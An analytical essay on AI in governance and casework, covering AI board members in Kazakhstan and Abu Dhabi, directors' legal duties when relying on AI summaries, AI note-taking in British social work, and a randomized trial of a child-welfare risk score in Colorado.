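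SKAI's independence is also doubtful, because a government ministry owns its language model and its supercomputer belongs to Kazakhtelecom, one of the companies in the fund's portfolio. Few people would consider a human director independent if they had similar ties to the shareholder and a subsidiary. The fund's rules bar members from voting on matters in which they have a conflict of interest, but it is unclear how this would apply to SKAI when Kazakhtelecom is on the agenda.

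The regulator's opinion had no visible effect. In May 2026 the stock exchange, KASE, still put the board at "eight people" in *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026). The fund's own list of eight includes SKAI. Profit.kz's *«Самрук-Казына» планирует получить эффект в $1,3 млрд от внедрения ИИ* reports that the fund wanted AI to take part in 70 per cent of management decisions within two years. The fund got a new head in December 2026, while the president was calling for major reform, according to Kemelova's *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (2026).

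### A voice without a vote in Abu Dhabi

International Holding Company (IHC), a very large investment group in Abu Dhabi, chose a more cautious arrangement. It announced that a system named Aiden Insight would attend its board meetings as a non-voting observer and supply analysis of risks, finances and compliance (IHC, 2024). This is decision support, as the term is used for casework, and it raises none of Ospanov's problems about ballots and quorums.

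Almost everything known about Aiden's work comes from IHC, the company whose board meetings it attends. Aiden attended its first on 6 May 2024, according to Aletihad's *IHC's Aiden Insight sets new benchmark for integration of AI* (2024). When the newspaper later asked whether Aiden had suggested a $5 billion share buyback, IHC replied that the board had initiated it and that Aiden "supported the decision". *Aiden Insight plays a stellar role in decision making at IHC* (Reddy, 2024) repeats IHC's claim that Aiden had spotted a significant saving that human analysts had not immediately seen. IHC did not say how large the saving was or where it was made.

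Later announcements are no more specific. Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone* (2025) reports that a second version recommended discipline in allocating capital and continued vigilance about risk, which no board is likely to oppose. In Zawya's press release *IHC's AI Board Observer Aiden Insight elevates corporate strategy with real-time insights*, the chief executive says his executives have adopted its recommendations. The release also attributes to Aiden a quotation praising the company's "robust strategy and execution", and a human observer who supplied such praise for publicity would have little reputation for challenging the company.

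### One AI board against six human ones

Better evidence of ability comes from an experiment by researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton, led by Stanislav Shekshnia and Valery Yakubovich. They gave six boards of human executives and one board of AI agents the same business case and agenda. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes the AI board as a multi-agent simulation in which several language-model agents debate, follow standard board procedure and use a structured memory system.

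Each human board met for two hours and then assessed itself. Independent experts and AI assessors also rated all the boards on eight criteria: decision quality, ease of implementation, collective learning, participation, use of facts, fairness of process, depth of exploration and the chair's performance. The AI board did better in almost every respect. Stern reports that the assessors complained that the human boards "hesitated and circled around options" and showed "limited engagement with the pre-read". The AI board cited figures from the papers, reconciled discrepancies between them and turned its choices into concrete actions. It did worse on the informal, interpersonal and cultural side of governance.

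This should worry directors, since it is embarrassing to lose by failing to read the papers. But one AI board is a very small sample, and a different model or set of instructions might have produced different behaviour. The assessors also rated the meetings, and nobody could find out whether the decisions would have worked. Some of the assessment headings gave credit for things language models do by default, such as quoting the documents and giving every participant a turn.

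Apparent decisiveness may also be premature agreement. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared human group chats with matched discussions among language models on logic puzzles and other reasoning tasks. The groups of models followed the majority more often, shared less of the information that only one member held, and converged earlier. A correct minority view prevailed mainly when a member repeated it early. The study did not cover boards, but a board exists partly so that the one director who has seen a similar deal fail can hold up the other seven, and an assessor reading a transcript could easily score that delay as going in circles.

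The executives in the simulation had no owners to answer to, no staff to face afterwards and no risk of a lawsuit. The experiment cannot show whether personal liability would have made them read the papers or made them more timid. It also gave everyone the same information, whereas real chief executives have some choice about what the board sees. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira, 2026) models that choice. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice from the directors but also gives them grounds for dismissal. If AI supplies the advice privately, the chief executive gains less by sharing. Companies respond by appointing less independent boards. The chief executive is more open with these boards, but they monitor less. In the model, giving the directors AI as well undoes only part of the harm. The paper is theoretical and has no data, but it identifies a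 harm that no comparison of meetings would detect.

Neither lead researcher wants to replace directors. Shekshnia suggests using AI to digest papers, to generate alternatives when management offers only one, and to show the chair who has not yet spoken. In the most ambitious use he describes, AI could take part almost as a member. Yakubovich worries that a single mistake by an AI system can escalate quickly, and he expects much of managers' future work to be placing people where they can catch such mistakes. Evidence from working companies is scarcer. In *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, Stadler and Reeves describe spending a year bringing AI into the meetings of a company's executive team, one level below the board. They concluded that AI was valuable because it differed from the people in the room.

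### What directors may leave to others

British law would not allow a SKAI either, though its rule on human directors is looser than Kazakhstan's. The Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. The others may be companies, because a company is a legal person, but an AI system is not a person in law. In 2015 Parliament passed a rule that would require all directors to be human, with exceptions, but governments delayed bringing it into force for years.

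The Act also requires each director to exercise independent judgement. Directors may take advice and follow it, as long as they make the decision themselves. A separate duty requires the care that a reasonably diligent person in the role would take, and more from a director with special expertise. After Barings Bank collapsed in 1995, the English courts held that directors may delegate tasks and trust the people who perform them, but must keep supervising them and understand the business well enough to do so. A board that delegates its reading to software it cannot assess would struggle to meet that standard.

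Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. Its corporate statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers, employees and board committees, and on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Because the statute refers to persons, a director who relies directly on a chatbot's answer is probably in a weaker position than one who relies on a report that an officer prepared with AI and is willing to defend.

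The protection has limits. The directors of Trans Union approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without having seen the merger agreement. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent and held that the talk was not a report they could rely on. The state legislature responded by letting companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many did. A Delaware director who trusts a bad summary may therefore breach a duty without owing damages.

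### The missing appendix

Suppose a manufacturer is thinking of closing a factory with 180 employees. The finance director writes in a paper that the factory loses £2 million a year and would cost £5 million to close, so the closure would pay for itself in two and a half years. In Appendix 14, the factory manager explains that £1.5 million of the annual loss is the factory's share of head office costs, which the company would still have to pay after the closure. The real saving would be £0.5 million a year, and recovering the £5 million would take ten years.

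The secretary uses an AI tool to summarise a 400-page board pack in six pages. The summary covers the finance paper, the redundancy terms and the plan for telling customers. Every sentence in the summary is accurate, but it omits Appendix 14. The directors read it, ask sensible questions about redundancy pay and vote to close the factory.

Humans made the decision at every point where the law requires them to, and the directors had the full pack on their tablets. Their error is a form of automation bias. In Britain, a court would ask whether a reasonably diligent director facing a decision of this size would have looked beyond six pages, or at least asked whether anyone at the factory objected. I expect the court would answer yes to at least one of these. In Delaware, the directors would argue that they relied in good faith on an officer's report, and they might well succeed.

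The employees could not bring either case. British directors must have regard to employees' interests, but they owe that duty to the company, so only the company, or shareholders acting on its behalf, can sue over it. Employment law protects employees better, because a British employer planning 20 or more redundancies at one site within 90 days must first consult their representatives. The factory manager's figures might come out during that consultation, provided the board is still willing to change its mind.

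The secretary could easily have prevented the mistake in either of two ways. One was to have the tool list every document in the pack and note whether each supported the recommendation, then check the list against the index. This is process work that a junior colleague could do. The other was to talk to the factory manager beforehand. A secretary who had heard him complain about the head office charge would have looked for his appendix in the summary and noticed at once that it was missing. Gray does not give this example, but it supports his case better than general claims about what is uniquely human.

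### Regulators on the human in the loop

Financial regulators have begun to doubt that having a person approve each output provides much protection. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested in May 2026 that retaining overall accountability matters more. This view makes sense in a bank, where a model may score more applications in an hour than a reviewer could read in a month.

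Under rules in force since 2016, British banks already have to assign responsibility for each main part of the business to a named senior manager, and regulators can penalise a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. A law firm's article on Mondaq says that a human in the loop cannot fix a badly designed system, and that regulators and the public will hold firms and their senior managers responsible for the models they use.

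The reviewer of a loan application can change only that result, while an accountable executive can move the threshold, order a check of a thousand past refusals or switch the model off. But the executive first has to learn that something is wrong, and the lawyers on Mondaq suggest that AI makes this harder. It spreads knowledge of a system across technology, compliance and risk departments, and employees who feel remote from the system's decisions are less likely to speak up when a result looks odd. Accountable executives therefore still need staff who look at individual cases.

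Penalties also work slowly. One imposed two years later does not help an applicant who needed the loan in June, although the bank can at least repay her. If an agency wrongly removes a child, the family cannot recover the lost years, so the regulators' argument is weaker in child protection than in banking. In a boardroom, the choice between the two safeguards hardly arises, because the directors who review the summary also answer for the decision, and nobody above them will open Appendix 14 if they don't.

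## AI note-taking in social work

Unlike the directors who missed Appendix 14, who could have opened it, a social worker who relies on an AI summary often has no original document to check, because the summary is of a conversation in somebody's home. Such summaries are now common in British social work. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that 85 councils use Magic Notes, one such product, made by Beam.

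Social workers have good reason to want help from AI note-taking. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, cite an estimate that social workers spend at least 68 per cent of their time on writing and other work with text. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, puts the time they spend face to face with the people they support at only about 20 per cent of the working week.

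### From a conversation to a draft assessment

Suppose a social worker visits a mother whose six-year-old son has been hitting other children at school. The worker explains the note-taking tool, asks the mother's permission to record, and puts her phone on the table. Speech recognition software transcribes the conversation. A language model then summarises the transcript under the headings of the council's assessment template, using prompts the council has agreed. It may also suggest actions. The worker edits the draft, signs it off and pastes it into the council's case system. Meers and colleagues describe the transcript as temporary, so the summary may outlast the only full account of what the mother said.

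The transcript records what people said, and it can be wrong. Speech recognition is less accurate for some accents, dialects and speech disorders, and it might turn "I'd never hit him" into "I nearly hit him". But anyone with the recording could check the wording by listening, so transcription is a matter of process.

The record becomes an interpretation of the family when the model turns the transcript into a summary, before the worker has written anything. For example, a mother might say, "He's been a nightmare since his dad went. Some nights I just shut his door and let him scream." The model might write that she sets firm boundaries at bedtime after a separation, or that she leaves her son alone in distress. Both versions are based on the same words, and replaying the recording would not show which is right. The template adds to the interpretation, because the closed door reads as a fact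 about the mother under "parenting" and as a fact about the father leaving under "family circumstances".

*AI is being used in social services* (Sleep, Maitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who drafted documents with ChatGPT. The draft called a doll that someone had used for sexual purposes an "age-appropriate toy". This was a serious error of interpretation, since the doll itself was real. The state's information commissioner then banned generative AI in child protection.

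Stephen Morgan, who directs social work services for Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, describes Magic Notes as "a Dictaphone and a typist" and says his council does not ask the tool to analyse anything. He was speaking at a webinar run by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, which published the transcript as *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* His description is fair for the tool's transcripts, but he also said that it produces the list of actions from a supervision meeting. A typist who decided which parts of a conversation to keep and what should happen next would be doing some of the social worker's job.

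### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches the effects of AI on society, studied these tools in a project called *Transcribing trust*. Between spring and autumn 2025, its researchers conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, covering 17 councils in England and Scotland. They published the results in February 2026 as *Scribe and Prejudice*. CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on social care law, has summarised the report in detail. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, presented the findings at the CELCIS webinar.

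Most of the social workers saved time. Some halved the time they spent producing documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. A few said they could finish work at a normal hour for the first time in years, and some neurodivergent and disabled staff found the tools transformative. Some social workers recorded whole visits, while others only dictated their notes afterwards. Many preferred to use the tools only in meetings with other professionals, partly because some families had bad memories of being recorded by the police.

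How carefully workers checked the drafts varied just as much. Some checked each draft line by line and saved no time, while others spent about two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the text into the system. An hour of talk at 150 words a minute produces a 9,000-word transcript, which takes 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A worker who spends two minutes is therefore comparing the summary with her memory, and she may have taken no notes to refresh it. She would probably notice a startling fabrication, but she could easily miss that the summary left out a remark.

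One AI draft referred to suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation, but the worker removed the passage before it reached the council's system. Other drafts contained the wrong names, or focused on pets and the weather when the worker wanted a record of how the parents' arguments distressed their child. One social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific". Nobody admitted to letting such errors through, but some said they had seen them in colleagues' records. Because councils also use AI to search long case histories, a later summary could repeat an uncorrected error as fact.

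Interviews cannot show how often any of this happens, because people remember striking errors and cannot count the ones they missed. To estimate a rate, a council would have to take a random sample of visits and compare each recording with the signed record. The sample would need to be large. Even if a check of 300 records found no serious inventions, the council could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate was below about 1 per cent. For comparison, the sample should also include visits that were recorded but written up by hand. Parker, an associate director at the institute, accepts that the tools may do as well as an overstretched social worker's own notes, or better.

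Councils mostly measured efficiency, in hours saved, assessments completed, visits per worker and waiting list length. Some also asked about staff wellbeing or the quality of records, and a few with more resources involved people who had been in care. CASCAIDr reports almost no systematic evidence on whether decisions became better or fairer. According to Community Care, practitioners in an evaluation that Beam itself commissioned reported savings and better conversations, but also inaccuracies and unfounded assumptions that could take a long time to correct.

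### Does writing the notes help a worker think?

Many social workers do some of their thinking as they write. A worker who writes up a home visit herself has to decide whether a closed door matters more than an empty fridge, and may realise halfway through a sentence that she never found out where the child sleeps. This resembles Schön's reflection-in-action, though it happens at a desk. Meers and colleagues call writing "central" to social work because it is part of making an assessment and forming a judgement.

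According to Verkkouutiset's *Asiantuntija tekoälystä sosiaalialalla*, Katri Ylönen, who teaches social services in Finland, argues that many interpretations take shape only after the meeting. She also points out that software that picks up only speech will miss visible signs that a client is ill or anxious. A worker could describe these signs aloud for the tool to record, but this is not always practical, for example when a woman looks frightened of the partner sitting beside her.

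This argument is plausible, but it rests on professional experience, and the British studies did not measure whether workers notice less when software writes the first draft. Researchers could test it by showing social workers the same filmed visits, giving half of them an AI draft, and comparing what each group noticed. The argument also applies to only some of the writing, since typing the same date of birth into four forms does not help a worker understand a family. The National Workload Action Group's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording*, written for the Department for Education, notes that over-recording takes up more of social workers' time than it needs to.

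Supporters reply that less typing leaves staff more time and attention for people. The evidence on attention is fairly consistent, although it comes from staff describing their own work. Social workers told the institute that they felt more present when they did not have to look at a laptop. Morgan said some of his staff believed that writing notes by hand had taken up 30 to 40 per cent of certain complex meetings. The National Audit Office's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities* says that probation officers also reported better engagement.

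The evidence that families get the time saved is much weaker. Morgan's pilot saved staff up to nine hours a week on average, and he insisted that the council would not use the savings to raise caseloads. But at the time of the webinar the council had not yet repeated its study of how staff spend their hours, so he could only hope that the time was going to families. Only about 300 of the 1,100 people the council had trained used the tool regularly. Meers and colleagues cite medical research in which similar tools reduced documentation time but did not change the time spent with patients.

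Results from an English pilot suggest the opposite. In November 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care's press release *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) promoted the government's guidance on AI in social care. Its main example was adult social care in Swindon, where administrative time fell by 63 per cent. News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026) reports that the time spent writing up an assessment fell from four hours to one and a half, and the assessment conversation from an hour and a half to 30 minutes. One of the three and a half hours saved on each assessment was therefore time spent talking to the person, and conversation's share of the total fell from 27 to 25 per cent. It is hard to describe this as more time for care, although some of the lost hour may have been pauses for typing,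 and some people may prefer a shorter meeting.

Councils could keep the useful part of the writing and drop the rest by asking social workers to write a few sentences before opening the AI draft, covering what worried them, what they saw and what they still do not know. This would take perhaps five minutes, and workers could then check the draft against their own notes instead of relying on memory. The Danish clinicians who read a scan before looking at the machine's interpretation were protecting their judgement in much the same way.

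### What carers and social workers accept

Meers and colleagues surveyed people in England who look after someone, because many of these carers have dealt with social care. The sample came from an online panel, and they do not claim that it represents the public. They analysed answers from 1,102 carers, who read about a man or woman called Alex having a needs assessment at home. In one version, the social worker typed the notes. In another, software produced a summary, which she checked and corrected. In the third, she used the summary without checking it.

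The table gives net agreement with five statements, which is the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| The process... | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave enough information for a fair decision | 39 | 43 | −14 |
| was transparent | 35 | 41 | −20 |
| treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 53 | 27 | −17 |
| respected privacy and confidentiality | 53 | 15 | −3 |
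| gave Alex sufficient control | 18 | 6 | −44 |

Carers rated the checked summary about as highly as typed notes for information and transparency, and the small differences could be due to chance. They rated it clearly lower for privacy and for treating Alex as a person, so the human check did not remove those concerns. They rated the unchecked summary poorly on nearly everything.

However, the carers approved of a scenario in which the social worker made sure that the summary reflected the discussion and corrected it where necessary. Spending two minutes looking for glaring errors is closer to the version they rejected, and a family cannot tell which kind of check its record received.

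In their written comments, some carers were enthusiastic, some saw the tools as a regrettable necessity, and some rejected them for social care altogether. Meers told the webinar that most were cautious adopters, who would accept the tools on certain conditions. They wanted a human to make the decision and the person assessed to consent. Many also wanted the person assessed to see and correct the summary. This last condition would be easy to meet and probably more useful than a second professional check, because Alex, the person assessed, was the only one in the room besides the social worker.

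American social workers use AI widely and have mixed feelings about it. Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice*, surveyed 1,179 of them for the Moritz Center at the University of Texas at Austin between October 2025 and February 2026. Almost 64 per cent had used AI in their current job. The most common uses were correspondence and reports (33 per cent) and clinical documentation (29 per cent). Only 4 per cent used it to predict risk. More than two-thirds of those who rated AI for documentation found it very or extremely useful. Yet 44 per cent of respondents called AI a negative development for social work, and 32 per cent disagreed.

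Someone can hold both views, liking a tool while fearing its effect on the profession. One respondent worried that colleagues would lose the ability to solve problems "without the AI crutch". The survey also suggests that practice is less controlled in America than in British councils with a dedicated tool. About 45 per cent of respondents used ChatGPT or other OpenAI products, 42 per cent had no say in their workplace's decisions about AI, and two-thirds wanted clear ethical guidelines. The respondents chose to take part, and more than half worked in mental health, so the figures may not hold for child protection.

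### What the professional bodies require

Social Work England regulates social workers in England and can strike them off its register. Its 2019 professional standards require them to keep clear, accurate and up-to-date records that document how they reached their decisions. This duty has no exception for text drafted by someone or something else, so a social worker who signs an AI-written record is responsible for it. The code of ethics of the British Association of Social Workers (BASW), a membership body, also says records should be impartial, contain only relevant matters and specify the source of information. A draft falls short of this code if it mentions the family's dog for no reason or refers to "concerns about bedtime" without stating whose concerns they are.

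Under BASW's code, social workers should act with people's informed consent unless the law requires otherwise to protect someone from serious harm. That exception can justify an unwelcome visit, but it does not obviously justify a recording device, because the worker can take notes by hand. Consent is also less reliable when the person asking has power over the family. A mother under investigation may think that refusing will look as if she has something to hide. Her agreement means little unless the worker makes clear that refusal has no consequences and does not note a refusal in the file as evidence of poor cooperation. Some social workers told the institute that they would not record people with paranoia or schizophrenia, because the device itself would distress them.

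It is less clear how far AI may contribute to a decision about someone's care. Because social workers have a duty to use professional judgement, they cannot let software decide, but they can let it inform their decision. Procedures Online's *Artificial Intelligence*, a manual for adult social care, likewise says that AI should support practice without replacing staff's judgement, and that decisions always need human oversight. A list of suggested actions could meet these requirements and still influence what the worker thinks of first.

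Councils set their own rules on where the tools can be used. Some bar them from statutory assessments, mental capacity decisions and safeguarding, but Dumfries and Galloway began with its adult protection team, partly because the work was statutory and complex. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), the guidance the government promoted with the Swindon figures, is meant to reduce such variation in England, but it is non-statutory. Social Work England is also still gathering evidence, and in *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* it describes two studies it commissioned in 2025.

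### The worker as a moral crumple zone

The institute found that social workers "assume full responsibility" for these tools. Rowley quotes this passage in *Scribe and Prejudice* when discussing probation staff. This responsibility may put social workers in the "moral crumple zone" that Kandikatla and Radeljić warn about. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish took the term from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that a person who takes the blame similarly protects the system and those who built it. One of her examples was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew misread the situation. Public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

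The term fits a social worker who signs a flawed summary only if she had little control over the error and still takes most of the blame. She had a good deal of control over the invented suicidal thoughts, because she had been in the room, had the draft in front of her, and had to approve it before anything entered the file. She might also have had an afternoon to check it, whereas the pilots had about four minutes. If she had the time but only skimmed the draft, blaming her is as fair as blaming someone who signs a trainee's report unread.

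But if her manager has given her three more families because the tool saves time, the council is largely responsible for her two-minute check. The workers Parker describes mostly still decided for themselves how to use the time they saved, but one team leader thought higher caseloads or quicker appointments might follow.

Workers have hardly any control over errors of emphasis. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) reports a study in which Google's language model Gemma played down women's physical and mental problems compared with men's when it summarised case notes. The models in councils' current tools may behave differently. But a social worker reading one woman's summary could not detect such a pattern, which appears only across many summaries. *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, a report for Social Work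 England, found low awareness of this kind of bias. Elish's term fits almost exactly here, because by signing the worker vouches for something she has no means of checking.

BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning that workers could face "professional or legal repercussions". This is a prediction, not evidence that a regulator has already punished anyone. Under English law, councils also bear some of the responsibility. A council is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, and data protection law makes it answerable for the accuracy of the records it holds. But a council cannot appear before Social Work England in a worker's place, and only the worker can lose her registration.

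Isabelle Trowler, the government's chief social worker for children and families, said when the guidance came out that organisations "must take responsibility" for how they govern and support the use of AI. Mondaq's *Children's Social Care Needs Safer Data Sharing* reports a late-2025 Local Government Association survey in which 79 per cent of responding English councils used AI in children's services, but only 4 per cent had an AI strategy specific to those services. A council could start by keeping each recording until the family has read the record, though this would reduce the family's privacy. The worker could then check the summary against the recording, and the mother could prove what she said about the bedroom door.

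## A risk score for reports of child neglect and abuse

In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, teams meet in the morning to decide which families a social worker should visit. About three quarters of their discussions last less than 15 minutes. From November 2020, the teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for some of the families.

### What the number predicts

Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology built the tool that produces this number. They fitted a formula to about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014, each covering one child named in one report. The formula estimates the chance that the agency will place a child in foster care within two years. It could use several hundred facts about the household, but not race, ethnicity or disability. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's past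 contact with child protection.

The tool sorts children into 20 bands. The chance of removal is less than half a per cent in band 1, 14 per cent in band 15 and 48 per cent in band 20, so the last five bands cover a much wider range of risk than the first fifteen. Workers knew this, but in meetings they seem to have discussed only the band. If one child who was later removed and one who was not were randomly chosen, the removed child would have the higher predicted risk about 76 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing.

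The score is a forecast of what the agency will do over two years, and the formula takes no account of the report that the team is discussing. The team has to decide whether that report justifies a visit now. If a caller clearly describes sexual abuse in a family the agency has never met, the child may get a low score even though state law requires an investigation. Another child may get a high score because of a long file, even though today's report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect and the agency should not investigate.

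### Two families and one investigator

Even a perfect forecast of harm would not fully settle which family a team should visit. Suppose the team has one investigator free and two families on its list. The agency has known the first family for years, and a health visitor, a school counsellor and a drug clinic are already involved. The chance that a child in that family comes to serious harm is 40 per cent without a visit and 38 per cent with one. In the second family, a new mother has depression that nobody has noticed. Her baby's risk is 15 per cent without a visit and 5 per cent with one.

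The score would probably rank the first family higher because it has the longer history. But suppose there are 100 families of each kind and the agency can make only 100 visits. Visiting the second kind would spare ten families from harm, compared with two for the first. An auditor who checked only whether the agency had visited families that later came to harm would prefer the worse choice, visiting the first kind, because 38 of those families would come to harm even after a visit, but only five of the second kind would.

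The earlier formula for when to visit assumed that a visit always prevents the harm. Let p again be the chance of harm without a visit, L the loss if it happens and C the cost of intruding on a family that was coping, and let q be the chance of harm after a visit. The agency should then visit when:

(p − q) × L > (1 − p) × C

If harm is 19 times as bad as a needless visit, the earlier formula would send an investigator to both families, since both are far above its 5 per cent threshold. The new formula would send one only to the second family. For the first, 0.02 × 19 is 0.38, which is less than the 0.60 counted against a visit. For the second, 0.10 × 19 is 1.9, which is more than the 0.85 counted against a visit.

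At a risk of 40 per cent, the first family probably needs something stronger than another visit. But q is hard for any agency to know, because no family can be both visited and left unvisited. Experienced workers have to guess, and they may guess badly. Still, they might hesitate to follow the ranking because of earlier investigations. Grimon and Mills report that the agency had already investigated 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children in the previous year.

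### A trial with 4,681 children

The trial ran for 17 months, until 29 March 2022, and the February 2026 version of the paper analyses 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. When a family first appeared, the software randomly assigned it to have a score or not, using the mother to identify the household. The family kept that assignment if it was reported again. After a member had read out the caller's account, the team opened the tool and saw either a score for each child, with the highest displayed most prominently, or a screen with no score. All members had to agree on what to do. Managers encouraged them to consult the tool, but there was no penalty for ignoring it.

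Teams recorded a score in 73 per cent of the cases where one was available. They probably used scores more often than that, because a busy note-taker can forget to record one.

To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers had not had. They began counting 30 days after each report so that medical care arranged by an investigator would not be counted as harm. Children whose teams had no score later had 16.6 injury-related hospital visits per 100 children. Children whose teams had the tool available had about 13.2, or 21 per cent fewer.

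That estimate is uncertain. Its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 6.5 fewer visits per 100 children, and the more usual 95 per cent interval would just include no change. The p-value is 0.068, so if the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about seven times in 100. A wider index of harm, which also covers outcomes such as emergency admissions and exposure to drugs, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about a ninth of the gap between children the agency removed during the trial and those it did not. The researchers had registered the parts of the index in advance but not the way they combined them.

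Earlier versions of the paper reported that injuries fell by 29 per cent. That figure came from a smaller sample of 3,431 children with longer follow-up, in which injury visits fell from 21 to 15 per 100. The newer version includes every child, even those reported so late in the trial that there was little time for a hospital visit to be counted. Grimon and Mills still think the full sample understates the benefit, but they use it throughout because they had not registered the smaller one in advance, which is probably the main reason for the change. The lower figure is the better one to quote.

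The random assignment also had errors. A coding error overwrote the status of some children, and the researchers dropped 238 of them. An attempted repair then gave large groups of siblings with no recorded mother a better chance of getting the tool. Three such siblings had a one in eight chance of going without it, instead of one in two. The analysis corrects for this, but another 80 children moved from the group without scores to the group with them. Under the most pessimistic assumption about those 80, the p-value for the harm index rises to 0.10.

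The people who made these errors also built the tool. Vaithianathan's centre assigned the families and gave the researchers the scores and assignments, and she and Emily Putnam-Hornstein led the research programme that included the trial. Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the developers, and a Princeton health centre funded the project, but they thank Vaithianathan's centre for its "indispensable support". A plan registered in advance and hospital records from outside the agency are good protection against wishful analysis, though a second trial by people with no such ties would be better.

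### The same number of visits to different families

The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, and children in band 20 were about as likely to get a visit with the tool as without it. More visits, whether overall or to families with high scores, therefore don't explain why there were fewer injuries.

Teams seem instead to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Investigators found an injury on 6 per cent of the children they visited when teams did not have the tool, and on 11 per cent when they did. Children whom teams decided not to visit also came to less harm afterwards when a score had been available, although that result is less certain. Since nobody investigated those children at that point, the most likely reason is that teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

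The meeting notes give some evidence of how this happened. With the tool available, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59 to 63 per cent, and the share with words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", rose from 65 to 69 per cent. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of the family's past left the team with more attention for what was new in the call. The gains were concentrated in difficult reports, such as those where the notes contained "unclear" or a question mark. This explanation is reasonable, but counting words is a crude way to study thinking, and the researchers cannot rule out that seeing any number at all reminded teams to consider the family's history.

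If they are right, staff used the score much as they would use a colleague's opinion of how serious a case looked from the file, rather than as a ranking to obey.

### Who benefited

Without the tool, hospital records showed more harm among Black, Hispanic and low-income children and among girls than among other children. The table gives the estimated change in each gap when the tool was available. Low income here means the family received food stamps.

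| Group | Children in group | Change in the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 170 | −62% | 0.55 |
| Hispanic | 816 | −82% | 0.16 |
| Girls | 2,452 | −80% | 0.10 |
| Low income | 2,977 | −55% | 0.17 |

All four gaps narrowed by a lot, but chance could account for any one of these changes. Earlier versions of the paper reported strong statistical evidence for the four together, but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to the way a software command handled their data. The tool showed no sign of widening these gaps and may have narrowed them.

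The findings on who received a visit are more striking but uncertain. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. With the tool, nearly all of that gap disappeared. Seeing a score of 4 may have led a team to question why it was about to send an investigator. But some of these comparisons rest on as few as 23 children, and the reduction in the gap is not statistically significant in the form of the analysis the researchers registered in advance.

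### What if the algorithm had decided alone?

State law did not allow the score alone to decide any case in the trial, so Grimon and Mills simulated that arrangement using the children whose teams had no score. They ranked those children by predicted risk and supposed that the agency had visited the top 30 per cent, the share the teams actually visited.

When the team's decision matched the one the ranking implied, the records already showed the outcome for the child. When the team visited a child ranked too low for a visit, the researchers assumed that skipping the visit would have done no extra harm, which favors the algorithm. When the team did not visit a child ranked high enough for a visit, the researchers tried a range of guesses about how much a visit helps.

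Even on these generous terms, and under realistic assumptions about how much a visit helps, teams with the tool did slightly better than the simulated algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant. So the trial is not evidence that teams with a score prevent more harm than the score alone. There was a clearer difference in which children would be investigated. The algorithm alone would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than teams without the tool did.

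A second simulation tested a milder rule that required the agency to visit every child with a very high score. Among children in band 20 whom teams without the score did not visit, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, which suggests those teams were missing children in danger. When teams had the score, later harm among unvisited children in that band was only 0.1 standard deviations above average. The rule would therefore have helped teams that could not see the score, but added little for teams that could see it and were free to disagree with it.

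### Smaller effects in two other counties

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a similar tool in another large western county. Vaithianathan's own centre develops this kind of tool, which if anything makes the modest results more credible. Each screening team in the county had an hour for up to four reports, and its members did this work only a few times a month, alongside their main jobs.

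After the county launched the tool in December 2021, a technical limit meant that only the morning teams could see scores. The study uses about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each covering one child in one report. It compares how decisions changed in the morning with how they changed in the afternoon. For example, if the investigation rate fell by three percentage points in the morning and one in the afternoon, this method would attribute a fall of two points to the tool.

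Teams investigated somewhat fewer low-risk reports when scores were available. They also used a less formal assessment for more of the cases they took up. This matters to parents because a formal investigation can lead to a person being listed on a state register and barred from certain jobs. But the effects were small, did not extend to higher-risk reports, and faded after the first months.

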